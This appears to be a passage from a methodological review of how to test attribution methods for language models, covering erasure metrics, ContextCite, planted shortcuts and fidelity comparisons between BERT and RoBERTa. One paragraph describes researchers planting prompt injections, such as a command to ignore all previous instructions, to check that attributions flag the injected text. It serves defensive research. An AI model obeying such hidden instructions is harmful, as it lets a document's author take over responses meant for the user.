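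Huang and Chan also ran a version of the soft test that reuses the attention weights from the original text. This stops the remaining tokens from gaining the attention that the missing tokens received, so the test measures only the loss of the missing tokens' content. For Llama, Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For Mistral, it came seventh on sufficiency and first on comprehensiveness. Like Oh and Schuler's subtraction, which also keeps the original attention weights, this version may not predict the effect of removing tokens in the ordinary way.

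With the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and ordinary attention, Grad-ELLM was narrowly first on comprehensiveness (0.420, against 0.416 for raw attention) and fifth of eight on sufficiency, where random scores came last. The claim in an appendix that random scores generally perform poorly under the corrected metrics doesn't match the main results above.

Another reason for caution is that the paper evaluates its own method with its own metric. The main text gives a default of 32 layers for Grad-ELLM, but according to an appendix, the researchers chose the number of layers for each dataset and model based on the corrected scores. The paper describes no such tuning for the other methods. However, the correction removes an advantage that Grad-ELLM had under the old metric. The case for Grad-ELLM is much weaker than the case for equal retention, which is sound whichever method wins.

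### Predict removals that the attribution has not seen

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency show whether an attribution found important tokens, but agreement also requires the scores to predict the effects of removals. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test this more directly. Their method explains a response by scoring parts of the context, called sources, which are usually sentences:

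1. Remove a random subset of the sources, keep the question, and compute the probability p of the original response. Repeat this with, say, 32 different subsets.
2. Convert each probability to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero.
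4. Use the remaining weights as the attribution.

With vⱼ equal to 1 if source j is present and 0 if it isn't, the linear model is

predicted log-odds = b + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

The penalty makes the method practical. In one example, the context had 98 sentences, but 32 runs were enough because only two sentences mattered much. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

To check the scores, the researchers removed new random subsets of the sources and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. They call this correlation the linear datamodeling score. They also measured how far the log-probability fell without the top one, three or five sources. On question answering and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention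 came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

A rank correlation is a weaker test than the agreement condition because it checks the order of the effects but not their size. Suppose the earlier scores for "not good" are log-odds: −2 for both words, +2 for "good", −1 for "not" and 0 for neither. The linear model, fitted to all four cases without the penalty, gives −2.5 to "not" and +0.5 to "good", the same as Shapley values. Its predictions are off by 0.75 in every case, yet their rank correlation with the actual scores is 0.8. A tester who cares about agreement should also report the prediction error.

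The good results for sentences also may not hold for tokens. Two sentences in an article probably interact less than the words "not" and "good" do, and deleting a sentence leaves the text more natural than deleting a word does.

ContextCite keeps the continuation fixed. Its definitions cover a whole response, but in the experiments it explains one sentence at a time and leaves the earlier sentences in place, where they may repeat a fact removed from the context. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also fits a linear model to the probability of the original response, so it has the same limitation.

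In a separate experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring sources and had Llama-3-8B regenerate its answers, which improved them on two question-answering datasets. This shows that the scores are useful for selecting context, but the experiment didn't test whether they predict how a regenerated answer changes when a source is missing.

### Plant a cause whose effect is known

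All these tests infer which tokens matter from how the model reacts to altered text. A tester can instead create a case where the important tokens are known in advance, as Bastings and colleagues did in 2022 by planting shortcuts in the training data. For example, the tester might add a meaningless word to half of the training reviews and label all of those reviews positive. If the trained model relies on that word, a faithful attribution should rank it first.

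The tester has to confirm that the model learned the shortcut. Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on fixed word weights, but the models did not learn the intended rule, so an attribution that recovered those weights would have been unfaithful.

Testing an attribution method on a planted shortcut gives weaker evidence about how it performs on a model trained without one. Training on the shortcut produces a different model, as retraining does in ROAR. The shortcut is also usually one word with a strong effect of its own, so a method can find it and still fail on "not good", where the meaning depends on both words. A harder test for a decoder would plant a rule that needs two words far apart, so that neither has any effect without the other.

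One can also plant text in the prompt without changing the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, instructions hidden in a document to take over the model's response. Some were handwritten, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions, and others were found by automatic optimization. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time for both kinds.

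This is better evidence about a deployed decoder than a planted shortcut, because it comes from a model people use. But a successful injection changes the response drastically, and most prompt tokens have much smaller effects. The 95% also leaves out false alarms, which are possible because even a context nobody has tampered with has a highest-scoring source.

### Do not use erasure scores to rank models

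Researchers have sometimes applied one attribution method to two models and called the model with the better erasure score more interpretable. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show why this fails. They took a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier for each of four datasets and ranked the tokens with integrated gradients. They then replaced the highest-ranked tokens with an unknown-word symbol, one at a time, until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens replaced. A text whose label never changes counts as 100% replaced.

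| | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT (%) | 35.0 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| Label never changed, RoBERTa (%) | 35.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 |

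F1 measures how well a classifier does its task. On the Wikipedia comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, BERT and RoBERTa had about the same F1, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. The difference comes from the 86% of comments for which RoBERTa's label never changed. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are not toxic, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so it was arguably correct for the label to stay the same.

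The ranking reverses if one leaves out the comments whose labels never changed. For the remaining comments, the figures in the table imply that RoBERTa's labels changed after an average of about 16% of the tokens were replaced, and BERT's after about 67%. The two averages cover different comments, so they don't show that RoBERTa's explanations are better, but the reversal does show how much the comparison depends on one scoring rule.

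The models' predictions also changed erratically when much of the text was masked. For a film review beginning "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%. Also masking "The" and "and", which left only "words" unmasked, raised it to 95%. Training on adversarial examples, texts altered to fool a classifier, changed the scores unpredictably too. BERT's fidelity on unaltered Civil Comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on which attack produced the examples.

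Crothers and colleagues conclude that erasure scores can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. They tested no decoders, but the problem is unlikely to be smaller for models that never trained with masks. The same limit applies, for example, to the editor test on Gemma-2b, where labels flipped more often for the fine-tuned model than for the instruction-tuned one. That difference doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's explanations are more faithful. Subtracting each model's random baseline helps a little, but if a model hardly reacts to any removal, an explanation's score can't differ much from the baseline.

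### Signs that a test has failed

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution does no better than random removal | The attribution is uninformative, other words carry the same information, or any removal at all disrupts the model | Remove repeated information together, and measure how unusual the changed texts are |
| The ranking of attributions changes with the replacement method | The test measures the reaction to the replacement | Repeat with a fluent substitute, and report every ranking |
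| Scores rise with the number of words kept | Attributions with larger scores get an easier test | Compare them at equal expected retention, with random scores included |
| Removing some words changes the output more than removing all of them | The words interact, or partly removed text confuses the model | See whether random removal does the same |
| The effect vanishes when the model writes the text again | The token affected the original wording but not the answer | Regenerate many times with and without the token, and compare how often each answer appears |
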